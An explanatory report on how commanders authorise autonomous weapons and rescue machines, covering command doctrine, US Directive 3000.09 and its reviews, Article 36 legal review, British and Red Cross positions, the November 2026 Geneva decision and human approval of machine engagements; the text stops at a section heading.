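# Authorising autonomous systems that fight and save lives alongside human forces

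## Command, control and autonomy in armed forces

Armed forces now field machines that can travel, search, carry casualties and attack with little or no contact with a human operator. A commander who sends out such a machine authorises its actions beforehand, in orders, and is accountable for what happens. Armies have long had to decide how much to leave to subordinates they cannot contact, and they now have to make the same decision about machines, with which they have less experience.

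Suppose enemy fire has pinned down an infantry platoon at the edge of a village. The platoon has two machines. One is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead and can circle an area, search for vehicles and dive into one. The other is a tracked carrier that can take a stretcher to an aid post two kilometres back. A soldier is bleeding, two enemy armoured vehicles are coming up the road, and jamming is weakening the radio links. The lieutenant in command estimates she has ten minutes before she loses contact with both machines.

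She has to make all her decisions about the munition and the carrier in those ten minutes. She must decide whether the munition may attack only the two vehicles she can see or any armoured vehicle that comes up the road, how far it may search, and when the permission lapses. She must also decide what should happen if a bus stops next to the target, and whether the munition should carry on, come back or ditch in a field if the link fails before it has found anything. The carrier needs fewer decisions. She chooses which casualty it takes and by which route, whether it may leave that route if something blocks it, and whether it sets off without a medic. In all of these, she is deciding how much to leave to a machine that she can no longer stop.

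### Command and control

When the link fails, the lieutenant will lose much of her control over the machines, but she will still be in command of them. *Command* (2024), a statement of the Australian Defence Force's basic doctrine, defines command as the lawful authority that a commander has over subordinates through rank or appointment. Command has five elements: responsibility (others expect the commander to do her duty to an accepted standard), authority (the right and power to direct people), accountability (she answers for the outcome and for how she reached it), decision-making and leadership. The same doctrine describes command as taking on responsibility "for taking and saving human lives", which fits the lieutenant's role with these two machines.

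Control is narrower than command. The Australian definition of control is a commander's authority over part of the activities of other organisations, including the responsibility for seeing that they carry out orders. In practice, it consists of direction, feedback, information and communication. Jamming stops communication and therefore feedback, leaving only the direction the lieutenant had already given. She keeps her responsibility, authority and accountability, but her new decisions no longer reach the machine.

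Armed forces already operate with gaps of this kind. The Australian Defence Force observes that submarines normally work with infrequent direction and feedback, while a landing from the sea under fire needs constant communication. Unlike the munition, however, a submarine has a captain aboard who can make new decisions and who answers for them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order to US departments on artificial intelligence in national security, defines a chain of command as a designated succession of individuals, which excludes machines. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and by that definition nobody can control the munition while the link is down.

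### Mission command, intent and rules of engagement

Armed forces usually deal with broken communications through mission command, in which the superior states the purpose and the limits, and the subordinate chooses the method. The Prussian army developed the idea, under the name *Auftragstaktik*, after studying the French army's victories under Napoleon. Prescriptive command, at the opposite end of the scale, relies on detailed orders and strict compliance.

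In practice, commanders mix the two, as Lieutenant General John Monash did at Hamel, in northern France, in 1918. During planning, he preferred to lead the attack with tanks, while his subordinates preferred infantry behind a moving artillery barrage. He thought either would work, so he accepted their plan. Once the fighting began, he insisted on one plan and one set of orders, because he had seen the confusion in Flanders when nobody properly coordinated tanks and infantry. His corps took its objectives in 93 minutes.

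Mission command depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state. It also covers resources and constraints where they matter. The lieutenant's intent might be to keep enemy armour off the road until the casualty is away and the rest of the company arrives. Australian doctrine requires subordinates to use initiative within that intent. If they cannot reach their commander and the plan no longer suits the situation, they are to depart from it and report as soon as they can.

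Whether a machine can be a subordinate in this sense is disputed. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that the human role is moving from control to command as robots gain autonomy, and that the popular standard of "meaningful human control" assumes that machines have little autonomy and that humans habitually micromanage them. In an earlier chapter with the same title, Devitt (2023) argues that command can secure responsibility for how a force uses a technology, even without constant direct control.

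Much military practice supports the argument, but with conditions. Australian doctrine calls for trust built over time, subordinates who explain the plan back to their commander, and continued checking; it treats "set and forget" as a fundamental error. It also prescribes more detailed orders for inexperienced teams and tighter control where trust is low. By that standard, a machine new to a platoon should get narrow, explicit orders, however capable it is. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" on whether machines can meet several principles of mission command, because much depends on the machine's function and its role beside people.

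A corporal who heard the lieutenant's intent would know from training and law not to fire on a crew that had climbed out with their hands up, although her sentence does not mention surrender. But for the munition, she has to turn the same sentence into a type of target, a stretch of road and a time, and then think about what those three leave out.

Rules of engagement are orders from higher command that limit when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons. They may forbid all fire into a village, for example, even when a shot would serve a lieutenant's purpose. The U.S. Department of Defense requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to follow these rules and the law of war.

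### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The most cited definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs how the US military develops and uses such weapons. It defines one as a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using the weapon against it.

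A semi-autonomous weapon system, by contrast, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer to impact by itself. Even a "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous, provided its crew follows procedures that maximise the chance that only the chosen target is within the seeker's reach when the seeker switches on.

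The Department's distinction therefore depends on how narrowly the operator chooses the target. It counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a particular model of tank. The lieutenant can change how her munition is classified by changing only her order. She is using it as a semi-autonomous weapon if she sends it against the two vehicles now on the road, and as an autonomous one if she sends it against any vehicle of that type that appears in the next fifteen minutes.

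Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that select and engage targets without further input, but an operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. This supervision requires a communications link. If jamming cuts the link, a munition launched under supervision will fly on unsupervised unless it is programmed to break off.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes that American definitions of autonomous weapons rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. An old and fairly simple weapon can therefore qualify. According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, one example is arguably the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could detect and destroy radar transmitters in the early 1990s.

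The directive does not cover the stretcher carrier because it does not apply to unarmed platforms. Devitt removes weapons from the definition to cover such platforms, defining an autonomous system as one that, after activation, can act without further intervention by an operator. An unarmed system can still do harm. For example, an uncrewed underwater vehicle might damage a protected reef or stray into another state's waters.

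The directive's wording may change, because in June 2026 the White House ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. It does not bind anyone outside the United States, and governments have not agreed on a definition to use in international talks.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses other terms, which classify weapons by a person's role in finding, choosing and striking a target. A weapon with a human "in the loop" strikes only after a person has chosen or approved the target. A weapon with a human "on the loop" strikes unless a person monitoring it intervenes. When humans are "out of the loop", nobody intervenes after activation. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" with the operator-supervised one.

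US policy does not require a human in the loop, despite a common belief that it does, according to Horowitz (2025) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Horowitz led the Pentagon's revision of its directive on autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published while the 2012 edition was still in force, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in the department's policy.

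The larger weakness of the labels is that they describe a person's position but not when that person decided, or about what. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A human was in the loop at launch and chose a specific group of tanks, but nobody has decided anything about an individual tank now under the trees, which may not have belonged to that group. If the swarm hunts for that tank anyway, "in the loop" accurately describes the launch but is misleading about the strike.

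A single mission can also fit more than one label, with people in the loop for one task and out of it for another. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack of June 2025 on airfields deep inside Russia, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could then adjust its own path if it lost the pilot's signal.

The label "in the loop" does not measure how much thought went into a decision. An operator who glances at an image for two seconds and presses "approve" is in the loop. A lieutenant who watches two vehicles for ten minutes, then limits her munition to 400 metres of road for 15 minutes, will be out of the loop when it attacks. It is far from obvious that the operator has exercised more judgement. A more useful account of either attack would state what the person chose (this vehicle, this formation, or anything of this type), when they chose it, and what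 they could see at the time.

### The rules of attack

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs attacks by any weapon, including autonomous ones. Three of its rules matter most here.

- **Distinction** requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objects, so the munition may strike an armoured vehicle on the road but not the tractor behind it.
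- **Proportionality** forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, so the lieutenant may not destroy one parked vehicle if she expects the blast to bring down a full schoolhouse.
- **Precautions** oblige those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians, for instance by waiting until a bus has passed.

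Unlike an operator who steers a drone by video, the lieutenant cannot apply all three while looking at the target. The operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explained in a report on the Geneva weapons talks of November 2026. The lieutenant has to judge proportionality in advance for every point on the road where the munition might dive, and for the whole time it might do so. The shorter the road and the time, the better her judgement will match what is there when the munition attacks. The International Committee of the Red Cross sees this difficulty of predicting and limiting effects as a serious obstacle to obeying the law.

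### Ability, authority and responsibility

Arguments about autonomous weapons often confuse three separate questions: whether a machine is able to strike, whether it is permitted to, and who is accountable for the strike.

A weapon may be able to do more than it is authorised to do. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole attack mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", and in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive went further, saying that the operator must make the final decision on each target. Just Security concludes that users operate a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one, through a mixture of design and operating procedure. Where only procedure restrains the drone, a new order could lift that restraint overnight without any change to the drone itself. A weapon can also be given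 a task beyond its ability, as when a lieutenant authorises an attack on two particular vehicles that the munition's sensor cannot tell from a third.

Under Australian doctrine, a commander who delegates authority remains accountable for the result, regardless of her own knowledge, contribution or fault. The doctrine's example is a 2017 US raid in Yemen in which an American serviceman died and which caused, by the military's own estimate, between four and twelve civilian casualties. The head of US Central Command told a public hearing that he was responsible for the mission.

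Moral blame is harder to assign. Under the usual conditions, which Devitt sets out, the person must have been free to decide, must have had the knowledge and capability to do so, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. If the munition strikes a school bus because of a sensor fault that no test had revealed, the lieutenant is accountable in the military sense but may not deserve blame. She seems much more blameworthy if she launched it with little idea of what its sensor would accept as a target.

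On the account Devitt adopts, legal responsibility requires that a person direct the system's activities and be accountable for its behaviour. That connection is harder to establish when the tanks in a formation scatter after a commander has approved it as a target. If the swarm then breaks the law of war by attacking them one by one, it is unclear, according to Just Security, whether command responsibility would extend to that commander.

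## What law and policy require before a commander may authorise

Before the munition reached the lieutenant's platoon, lawyers had to decide whether her country could lawfully use it, engineers had to test it, trainers had to certify its operators, and in some countries senior officials had to approve it. It was approved for particular targets, surroundings and ways of use. The lieutenant may not go beyond these, even if the munition is capable of more.

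This matters most when she chooses between sending the munition against the two vehicles she can see and sending it against any vehicle of that type. She can give either order in a few seconds, but her authority to give the second depends on whether other people sought the necessary approvals, perhaps years earlier.

### Australia's sequence of approvals

In 2019 Australia gave the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva a paper on its "system of control", which describes how these approvals fit together. A post in Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) treats the paper as an attempt to fill a gap in military AI policy, which has broad principles and performance metrics but little to connect them. Without an agreed structure for applying the principles, and a legal standard attached to that structure, engineers do not know what their metrics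 should measure.

The Australian approach spreads human control over the whole life of a weapon, from before anyone designs it until after someone has used it. For a loitering munition like the lieutenant's, the sequence would run roughly like this:

1. **Law and policy.** The government's treaties and defence policy rule out some weapons before any design work starts.
2. **Design.** The armed forces state what the munition is for, and engineers build in limits, such as a timer that ends the search.
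3. **Testing and legal review.** Testers find out how the munition behaves, and lawyers use their results to judge whether, and where, its use would be lawful.
4. **Acceptance, training and certification.** The army takes the munition into service and certifies the people who will operate it.
5. **Deployment.** Senior commanders decide whether to take it on a particular operation, and set limits on its use there.
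6. **Use.** Rules of engagement, targeting orders and finally the lieutenant's own authorisation narrow those limits to one stretch of road and fifteen minutes.
7. **Evaluation.** After the attack, the force examines what happened and corrects the earlier steps where necessary.

Each person in the sequence can narrow what the previous one allowed but cannot widen it. If the lawyers approved the munition for open country only, neither a general nor a lieutenant can authorise it for a town without sending it back to the lawyers.

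A weakness of this approach is that when many people share control of a weapon, each may assume that someone else has checked the difficult part. The lawyers may rely on a test that the engineers ran in a desert, and the commander who takes the munition to a river valley may rely on the lawyers. Everyone may then have signed without considering how the sensor performs in fog. A sceptic could also object that a decision in a procurement office is a poor substitute for judgement about a particular attack. The sequence overcomes that objection only if the lieutenant's order makes the last steps specific enough.

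### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Australia and the United Kingdom are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but its own policy requires legal reviews. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires lawyers to check that every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon the Department of Defense intends to buy or modify complies with domestic and international law.

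The legal review of a rifle is fairly simple. Lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether a soldier can aim it at a lawful target. They can leave the rest to the soldier. An autonomous munition automates part of the soldier's legal judgement because it identifies whether an object is of a type it may attack. The lawyers therefore need to know how often it is wrong, and in what conditions. They cannot learn this from a specification sheet, so the review depends on the quality of the tests.

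The lawyers may then approve the munition with conditions. If it reliably tells armoured vehicles from buses by day but confuses them at dusk, they could approve it for use only in daylight. The army would then have to include that condition in its manuals and training so that it reaches the lieutenant, who may be watching the road at dusk.

Article 36 has large gaps. Each state reviews its own weapons, chooses the method, and need not publish the result. The article also gives no guidance on software. An update can change what a munition accepts as a target without changing its hardware, and each state has to decide for itself when such a change is big enough to make the weapon new. The stretcher carrier would not normally need this review, since it is neither a weapon nor a way of fighting.

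### Testing and training

The American directive is more detailed than Article 36 about what testers must do. They must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, and look for unanticipated behaviour. After any later change, they must check that critical safety features still work. If the change gives the weapon a new operating state, or new ways of moving between states, the weapon may need new operational tests. This would apply to an update that let the lieutenant's munition continue its search after losing its link, instead of breaking off.

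The directive defines failure broadly, to include coding errors, jamming, decoys, operator mistakes and unforeseen situations on the battlefield. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that the commander did not mean to attack, or damage to civilians beyond what the law and her orders allow. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level and leaves an under secretary to set minimum thresholds.

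Operators and commanders must also understand the system. The directive requires an interface that clearly shows which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, reports the system's status, and has clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Each service certifies that its operators can use the weapon with appropriate judgement, and must periodically review their training. The lieutenant should therefore know before the battle what her munition will do if a bus drives in front of a tank.

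Recent evidence on how closely project teams follow such guidance is mixed. The Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials on 10 of more than 300 Pentagon AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's six tenets for responsible AI, which date from 2021. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that helps to teach these guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Ten officials are a small sample and some of the projects were at an early stage, so the figures cannot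 show how common these problems are. The tenets are also guidance in a memo, unlike the directive's tests, which are mandatory. Still, a weapon that nobody monitors after deployment could end up operating in conditions different from those in which it passed its tests.

### Directive 3000.09 and the senior review

The directive's central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or specify when a person must exercise this judgement, so a commander may do so in planning, at launch or during the flight.

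The rule on time and area is more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period, a geographic area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The lieutenant's munition cannot get further input while the link is jammed, so it must stop when its fifteen minutes are up or when it reaches the end of its 400 metres of road. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander who intends a search of several hundred square kilometres over six hours could satisfy the same wording, provided the weapon kept to those limits and its reviewers had accepted such a use.

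Most new autonomous weapons must pass two reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding, each by three of the Pentagon's most senior officials. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the second-highest US officer) take part in both. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

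Before development, reviewers check that the design allows for human judgement, keeps to limits of time and area, and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, demonstrations must have shown that the weapon, its manuals and its training work, a full legal review must be complete, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in surroundings, data or use that could make it fail. "Fielding" covers any operational use, so even a prototype needs the second review before it is used in operations.

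An approval covers only what the reviewers considered. If the armed forces substantially change the algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets of an approved weapon, or expect very different countermeasures, the weapon has to go through both reviews again.

Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, though they must still pass the ordinary legal and technical ones:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
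- operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed vehicles, ships or aircraft, or bases with people in them, against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as they fire only at objects;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, again only against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for instance by disrupting a machine's electronics.

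A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while an operator supervises it can therefore enter service without the three officials' approval, but an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets needs that approval.

If the lieutenant had been American, these exemptions would have limited her choice on the road. Her munition may never have gone to senior review if the army bought it as a purely semi-autonomous weapon. She could send it against the two vehicles she had selected. But the directive makes combatant commanders, who run US operations in each region, responsible for ensuring that nobody uses an exempt weapon outside its exemption without specific approval. So she would need that approval before ordering it to attack any vehicle of the same type, even if a menu on her screen included that option.

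In a case of urgent military need, any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review. The waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon, review its legality and use it within the law of war.

Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the Congressional Research Service reported in 2019, seven years after the senior review was created, that no weapon was known to have gone through it. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official told them that he could not comment on individual weapons. Perhaps the services had avoided building anything that needed approval, read the exemptions generously, or obtained approvals in secret. Human Rights Watch considers the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of these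 weapons. In *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic goes further and warns that the directive could make such weapons easier to develop. The warning has some merit, because a weapon that has passed a demanding review is easier to defend in public. But the review can also stop a weapon, and without the directive the Pentagon would have fewer occasions to consider doing so.

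For exempt weapons, the ordinary safety and legal reviews matter more, and the Pentagon has been shortening them for defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. In it, Hegseth called for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of the lawyers receiving the information they need, and told the services not to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change had created a new risk. Officials were to give interim approvals where tests indicated low or manageable risk, while others finished the paperwork. The memo did not change the rules on operational use. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported on 10 November that Hegseth had issued a "corrected copy",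 so some of these details may have changed.

Commanders have good reason to want a quick review, because a base without defences against drones is at risk. Ten days may be plenty for lawyers to review a jammer they have seen before, but it is enough for a gun that identifies its own targets only if the test results arrive complete and the lawyers know how to read them.

### Whether the 2023 directive still stands

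The 2023 edition was the latest publicly known in early December 2026, but it may already have been replaced. On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House memorandum ordering an update, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The 90-day deadline therefore fell in early September. The Pentagon may have missed it, or met it without publishing the result.

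In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its doctrine on how US forces choose targets, but did not announce or publish it. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and NDTV carries its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes an expected move from current practice, in which people initiate actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It states that the speed of future warfare may require fully autonomous systems. It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

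A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This describes a practice that could change without any amendment to the 2023 directive, which contains no such rule. The directive remains the best public guide to what an American commander must have before authorising an autonomous weapon, but anyone relying on it should first check for a newer edition.

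### British policy

The United Kingdom has no published equivalent of the Pentagon's two-stage senior review. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, does not rule out AI in weapons, but requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. That involvement can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. The paper also states that the UK has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them.

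Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (June 2026) reported that British defence officials were considering whether to lift requirements that humans always choose targets. One official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries were having similar debates. In Ukraine, where Russian jamming often cuts pilots off from their drones, AI-guided drones were increasingly able to choose targets themselves.

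The requirement that the officials reportedly wanted to lift is stricter than the one in the 2022 paper. A person who sets a munition's limits and lets it find a vehicle within those limits has been involved, but has not chosen the vehicle. Perhaps the officials had tighter internal rules in mind, or the report simplified the policy. Either way, the published requirement would already permit much of what they were discussing.

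The official's argument about adversaries is also weaker than it sounds. Jamming is a strong military reason to let a weapon finish an attack by itself, and would be even if every enemy obeyed the law. British forces' duties to civilians do not depend on the enemy's conduct, so an enemy's indifference to human involvement is no reason for them to stop caring about it.

### Three standards and one munition

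Governments and campaigners use several phrases for the human role they want, but it is hard to tell from the phrases alone what each would permit. Suppose the lieutenant orders her munition to attack any armoured vehicle of one type on 400 metres of road beside the village within fifteen minutes. Jamming cuts the link two minutes after launch.

**Appropriate human judgment**, the American standard, could permit the attack to continue, because the lieutenant exercised her judgment when she chose the target type, the road and the time. The standard also requires that the munition has passed senior review for this kind of use, that it stops at the limits she set, and that she has had the right training. It does not require that she be able to recall the munition.

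**Meaningful human control** has no agreed definition. Under a strict definition, people must understand the weapon, limit it and be able to intervene while it operates, so the munition would have to break off when the link failed. Under a looser one, tight limits on target, place and time are enough, and the munition might be allowed to continue. Most of the disagreement is over whether a person must be able to intervene until the end of the attack. Supporters of meaningful human command, the alternative that relies on a commander delegating within set limits, would not make the attack's legitimacy depend on that ability.

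**Context-appropriate human judgement and control** is the compromise wording in the draft text of the Geneva expert group. Under this wording, the control required depends on the surroundings. Fifteen minutes without contact might be acceptable on an empty road in open country. Beside a village where buses run, the same standard could require a shorter time, a narrower target description or an abort when the link fails. This flexibility makes the phrase easier for governments to accept, but two governments could reach opposite conclusions about the same road.

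The lieutenant would learn more from a list of the facts she needs: whether the munition may search for targets she has not seen, for how long, among which civilians, and what it must do when it loses contact. The expert group reached a similar view in 2023. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, its report concluded that states must not deploy a weapon that cannot comply with international law, and that they should limit the types of target, limit the duration and scope of operations, and train operators adequately.

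### Whether an autonomous system is "under command"

Some rights under international law depend on a force being under command, and that law developed when command was always held by a human who was present. Additional Protocol I describes a state's armed forces as organised forces, groups and units "under a command responsible to that Party for the conduct of its subordinates". The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires, among other things, that a warship be commanded by a commissioned officer and have a crew under military discipline. Under the traditional rules, only warships may carry out attacks and other acts of war at sea, so an uncrewed vessel with no commander in the legal sense might have no right to fight.

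*The Legal Requirement for Command and the Future of Autonomous Military Platforms* (Liivoja, Massingham and McKenzie, 2022) argues that this requirement need not prevent armed forces from using autonomous platforms. A platform can be under command if a person directs its activities and is accountable for its behaviour, even if that person is not on board or steering it from moment to moment.

The answer fits how navies already work. Admirals command fleets without steering the ships, and they remain in command of submarines they seldom hear from, although each submarine has a captain aboard.

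On this view, the lieutenant's munition is still under command after the link fails, because she directed it through her order and answers for what it does. Cases in which nobody gave real direction are harder. An officer of any rank who launches a swarm without knowing what it will search for has arguably directed very little. A munition under command can still make an unlawful attack, and who would then be liable is a separate question for the investigation afterwards.

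### The Red Cross proposals and the case for existing law

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants new binding rules. Its position, which it set out in 2021 and has since maintained, combines two prohibitions with limits on everything else. States should prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and should also prohibit those that target human beings. For the remainder, the ICRC proposes four kinds of limit:

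- on targets, for instance to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks;
- on duration, area and the scale of use;
- on the situation, for instance to places where there are no civilians;
- on the relation between people and machine, so that someone can supervise the weapon and intervene or switch it off in time.

The lieutenant's munition would meet some of these limits and fail others. It attacks armoured vehicles, which are military by nature, and operates briefly on a short stretch of road. But the road is next to a village, and she can no longer intervene. To satisfy the ICRC, she would probably have to choose a different stretch or set the munition to abort if it lost its link.

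A practical argument, as well as a moral one, supports the proposal against targeting people. While a tank remains a military object whatever its crew is thinking, it is unlawful to attack a soldier once he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and a sensor may not be able to recognise either.

Governments that oppose a ban reply that the law already covers these weapons. A commander must apply distinction, proportionality and precautions with any weapon, and Article 36 obliges most states to reject weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva's *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* records a statement from about 2018 in which Australia called a ban premature because nobody had agreed on a definition or understood how forces might use the technology. Australia also said that "uncontrolled or unpredictable systems have no military utility", which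 suggests that armed forces would avoid such systems out of self-interest. The Strategist's *Should Australia be LAWSless* reports that the United States also considered a pre-emptive ban premature, and that the United Kingdom thought one could be counterproductive.

The argument about definitions has lost some force, because the Pentagon has worked with a definition since 2012 and the ICRC's limits concern what a weapon does, so they can apply without agreement on which technologies count as autonomous weapons. The argument from self-interest is even weaker, because a commander who is losing may well accept an unpredictable weapon if most of the risk falls on someone else's civilians.

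The argument that existing rules suffice is better, but those rules are imprecise. They forbid the lieutenant to authorise an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive, but they do not specify whether fifteen minutes without contact is too long. Each state decides that for itself, usually in private. A treaty with fixed limits would make the answer clearer and easier for others to check. It would also sometimes forbid a defensible attack, such as one by a weapon that searches for warships for several hours across an empty stretch of ocean. Limits that vary with the surroundings would avoid that problem but lose some clarity.

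### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a few governments can block an agreement. In 2023 the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic listed the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Australia and the United Kingdom among the countries that had consistently resisted negotiating a binding instrument.

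In November 2026, the convention's Seventh Review Conference agreed on a two-year mandate for a group of governmental experts. Anews reported that the group is to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and make recommendations on its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty, and the group may recommend that the instrument be non-binding.

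Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not given a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. It pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called the month before for an instrument to be negotiated.

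The mandate does not require any state to change its weapons or its approvals while the experts work. For now, the limits on the lieutenant come from the existing law of war, her country's policy and the conditions its reviewers attached to her munition.

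## Dividing authority to use force between people and machines

Within those limits, a commander has to decide how much of an attack to leave to a machine. Armed forces have four main ways of dividing the task. A person can fire a machine's weapon by remote control, or approve each engagement that the machine proposes. The machine can engage by itself while a person watches, ready to stop it. Or a commander can authorise attacks on a class of targets in an area and let the machine choose among them. Many weapons, like the Altius drone, can work in more than one of these ways.

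### Firing through a remote machine

People make every decision about using force with the MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone. A pilot and a sensor operator sit in a ground station, sometimes thousands of kilometres away, and watch video from the aircraft. The pilot releases the missile, and the sensor operator can hold a laser on the target until impact.

Osborn's *Army Robot Vehicles Call for Fires in Test, Attack Targets* describes a similar US Army experiment on the ground. Engineers turned old M113 troop carriers into four robots and two Bradley armoured vehicles into control stations. The robots scouted, called for artillery and attacked targets "when directed by human decision makers", while the people stayed behind cover.

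Remote firing suits attacks in which the target is hard to identify but there is time to identify it. A Reaper carries no one, so its remote crew can wait for a child to leave a courtyard when a pilot under fire might not. But the crew needs a good link to the aircraft the whole time, and each aircraft takes several people to operate.

Failures typically occur because people misinterpret what they see. In August 2021, American forces in Kabul followed a white Toyota for about eight hours and concluded that its driver was preparing a bomb attack. He worked for an aid organisation. They fired a missile that killed ten civilians, including seven children. Tighter control over the weapon would not have helped, because the people controlling it had mistaken the driver for an attacker.

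### Approving each engagement

Under the next arrangement, software finds and tracks a target, and a person decides whether to attack it. This is roughly how air forces are starting to use uncrewed combat aircraft that fly with crewed ones. The US Air Force is developing "collaborative combat aircraft", uncrewed jets that will accompany its fighters, and Australia has Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat. A fighter pilot cannot steer a second aircraft by hand, so she gives it a task, such as searching the sky to the north, and its software flies it.

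In December 2025 an MQ-28 destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile over the Woomera range in South Australia. Boeing reported that a crewed F/A-18F fighter found and tracked the target and shared the data with the MQ-28 and with an E-7A Wedgetail, a crewed radar aircraft. An operator aboard the Wedgetail had taken charge of the MQ-28, and authorisation to engage came from the Wedgetail, so the authority to release the weapon lay with someone outside both the MQ-28 and the fighter beside it. This arrangement works well if everyone knows it beforehand, so an order for such a team should name the person who may release weapons and the person who takes over if the radar aircraft has to leave. The test was an easy case for whoever gave the approval, because there was no need to check whether the target was an airliner.

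Human approval requires a working communications link, seconds or minutes to think, and few enough targets for a person to consider each one. When a machine's suggestions are usually right, people tend to stop checking them. *From Tools to Teammates* (Neads, Galbreath and Farrell, 2021), a study for the Australian Army, notes that when people trust a system that recommends actions, their own failures come to mirror the system's error rate. An operator who always agrees with a system that is wrong about one target in twenty will also be wrong about one in twenty, so his approval delays the decision without preventing any errors.

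Some of the Australian officers whom Neads and colleagues interviewed foresaw operators deferring to the computer more deliberately. An officer who overruled it might have to explain to a court why he thought he knew better, and agreeing would be safer for his career. The researchers suggest designing such systems to give operators information instead of options. A screen that shows a vehicle's speed, shape and heat leaves more for the operator to work out than one that shows a red box marked "hostile". It is also slower, which is a real drawback when several vehicles appear at once.

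### Engaging unless a person vetoes it

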